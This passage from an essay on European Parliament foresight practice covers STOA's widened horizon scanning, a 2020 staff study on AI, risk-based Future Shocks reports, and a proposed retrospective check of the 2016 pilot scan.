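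The definition of horizon scanning has also widened. The European Parliament's later briefing *Evidence for policy-making* describes it as covering what people know today and what they can envisage, "including what is less likely to happen". The 2016 scan consisted of papers on technical trends and their consequences, and a trend is by definition already happening.

In June 2020, four years after its study on robots and more than two years before ChatGPT, STOA also published a study of AI itself by Philip Boucher, a member of its staff. *Artificial Intelligence: How Does It Work, Why Does It Matter, and What Can We Do About It?* covers current and speculative AI techniques, including general AI, and possible responses to them.

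The Parliament's research service now does some foresight that starts from risks instead of technologies. This approach became urgent only with the coronavirus pandemic, although experts had been warning of a pandemic for years. In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the service published a survey of 66 structural risks that Europe might face over the following decade, and it continued in 2022 and 2023 with reports called *Future Shocks*. An analyst who starts from a risk can ask which technologies might contribute to it, whether or not they are part of a physical machine.

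Staff have written a good deal about how the method works, but the assessment of the pilot projects that Van Woensel and Vrščaj promised in 2015 is hard to find. Someone could still make one by checking how many of the fears that participants listed in January 2016 had become real problems by 2026, and by looking for serious problems that were never on the list. The lists from other pilot projects would allow a comparison, and a list from a group that had used wild cards or probabilities on the same subject would allow a better one.
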